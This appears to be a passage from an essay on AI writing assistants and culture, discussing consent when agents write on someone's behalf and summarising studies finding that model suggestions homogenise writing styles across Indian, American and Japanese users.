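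But the chiefs at least met and debated the treaty before they signed it, whereas the father's agent could send its e-mail before his daughter knew about it. Nord's principle protects her no better than it protected her parents when she was the one asking.

An agent can still follow the recipient's customs in its wording, as GPT-4.5 did when it used a Japanese supervisor's surname. It can also adapt its refusal to the father's customs and offer to help him write to his daughter instead. But his customs are no substitute for her consent, even if they may explain why he asked. Developers need law and ethics to handle questions of consent, because the comparison with translation offers almost no help with them.

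### When a model changes the culture it adapts to

Translators have changed their readers' cultures. Luther's Bible helped shape modern German, and Schleiermacher wanted translations to enrich the language. But AI models also help millions of people write by completing their sentences, which no translator has done.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how a model's suggestions affect people's writing. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had always lived in the country where they were born. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, including an e-mail to their boss, on the same topics as in the later study of Sarvam-M. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they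 typed. The others wrote without suggestions.

The researchers then converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the Indian texts were to the American ones. They also trained a simple program to tell which country a writer came from:

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (1 is the maximum) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
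| Program's accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Program's accuracy, e-mails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The e-mails show the largest change. Of the 65 people with suggestions, 36 were Indian, so a program that always answered "India" would have been right 55% of the time, and 60% is only a little better. There were no mentions of festivals or favourite dishes in the e-mails, which suggests that the model also changed how people wrote.

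Two groups' writing can become more similar because either group changed, or both did. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who didn't, and Americans who had them with Indians who didn't. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 of a standard deviation, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, but Indian writing moved further. Corrected grammar did not explain the change.

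Some of the texts show the cultural detail that was lost when people wrote with the model's suggestions. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, still mentioned lamps and fireworks but added "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would fit almost any holiday. A writer without suggestions explained how to make biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". Nobody in the Indian group without suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, but three people did after the model had suggested it.

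Three people are too few to show that tastes changed, and the sample was small throughout. The similarity scores reuse the same texts in thousands of pairs, so the statistical tests make the result look more certain than it is. The suggestions also made Americans write more like one another, so part of the effect is a general loss of variety.

In a later experiment, reported in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three e-mails in their own languages to a supervisor. They wrote one alone, one with a direct draft from a model and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and similar softening phrases per 100 words. Compared with writing alone, the Japanese used 3.7 fewer with the direct draft,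 while the indirect draft changed their rate by only 0.2. The Americans used 4.9 more with the indirect draft, while the direct draft changed their rate by only 0.5.

So the influence isn't only from West to East. But on average, between 87% and 95% of the text in the final e-mails came from the drafts, and anyone who keeps that much of a draft will send an e-mail in its style. It is more telling that people left so much of an unfamiliar style unchanged, even in a message to their boss. Sakai and colleagues had also chosen drafts that contrasted as strongly as possible. All three models they used wrote less directly when prompted in Japanese, so the mismatch would ordinarily be smaller for Japanese workers.

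Neither experiment shows that a culture has changed, because neither tested how people wrote after they stopped using the model. But the researchers describe two ways it could happen. Agarwal and colleagues warn that text written with a model's help ends up online and becomes training data for later models. Sakai and colleagues add that people who receive e-mails written this way may adjust their own idea of what is normal. Switching to another company's model may not help, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that writing converges even when people use models from different companies. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that a model's rewriting weakened traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts, but describes the result as an upper limit, because few researchers have a model rewrite everything.

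Sakai and colleagues point out that cultures always change. A Japanese employee may be glad to send an e-mail with fewer apologies. Adaptation isn't neutral either, because a model that always added the apologies could preserve a habit that younger employees were about to drop.

This weakens the advice to fit a text to its readers' norms, which assumes that those norms exist independently of the text. House's cultural filter and AI researchers' comparisons of models with surveys rest on the same assumption. But a model's cultural alignment score could rise because people's values had moved closer to the model's. If an assistant told every daughter in a country that most families expect her to stay, more of them might stay, and the next survey would then support the assistant's claim.
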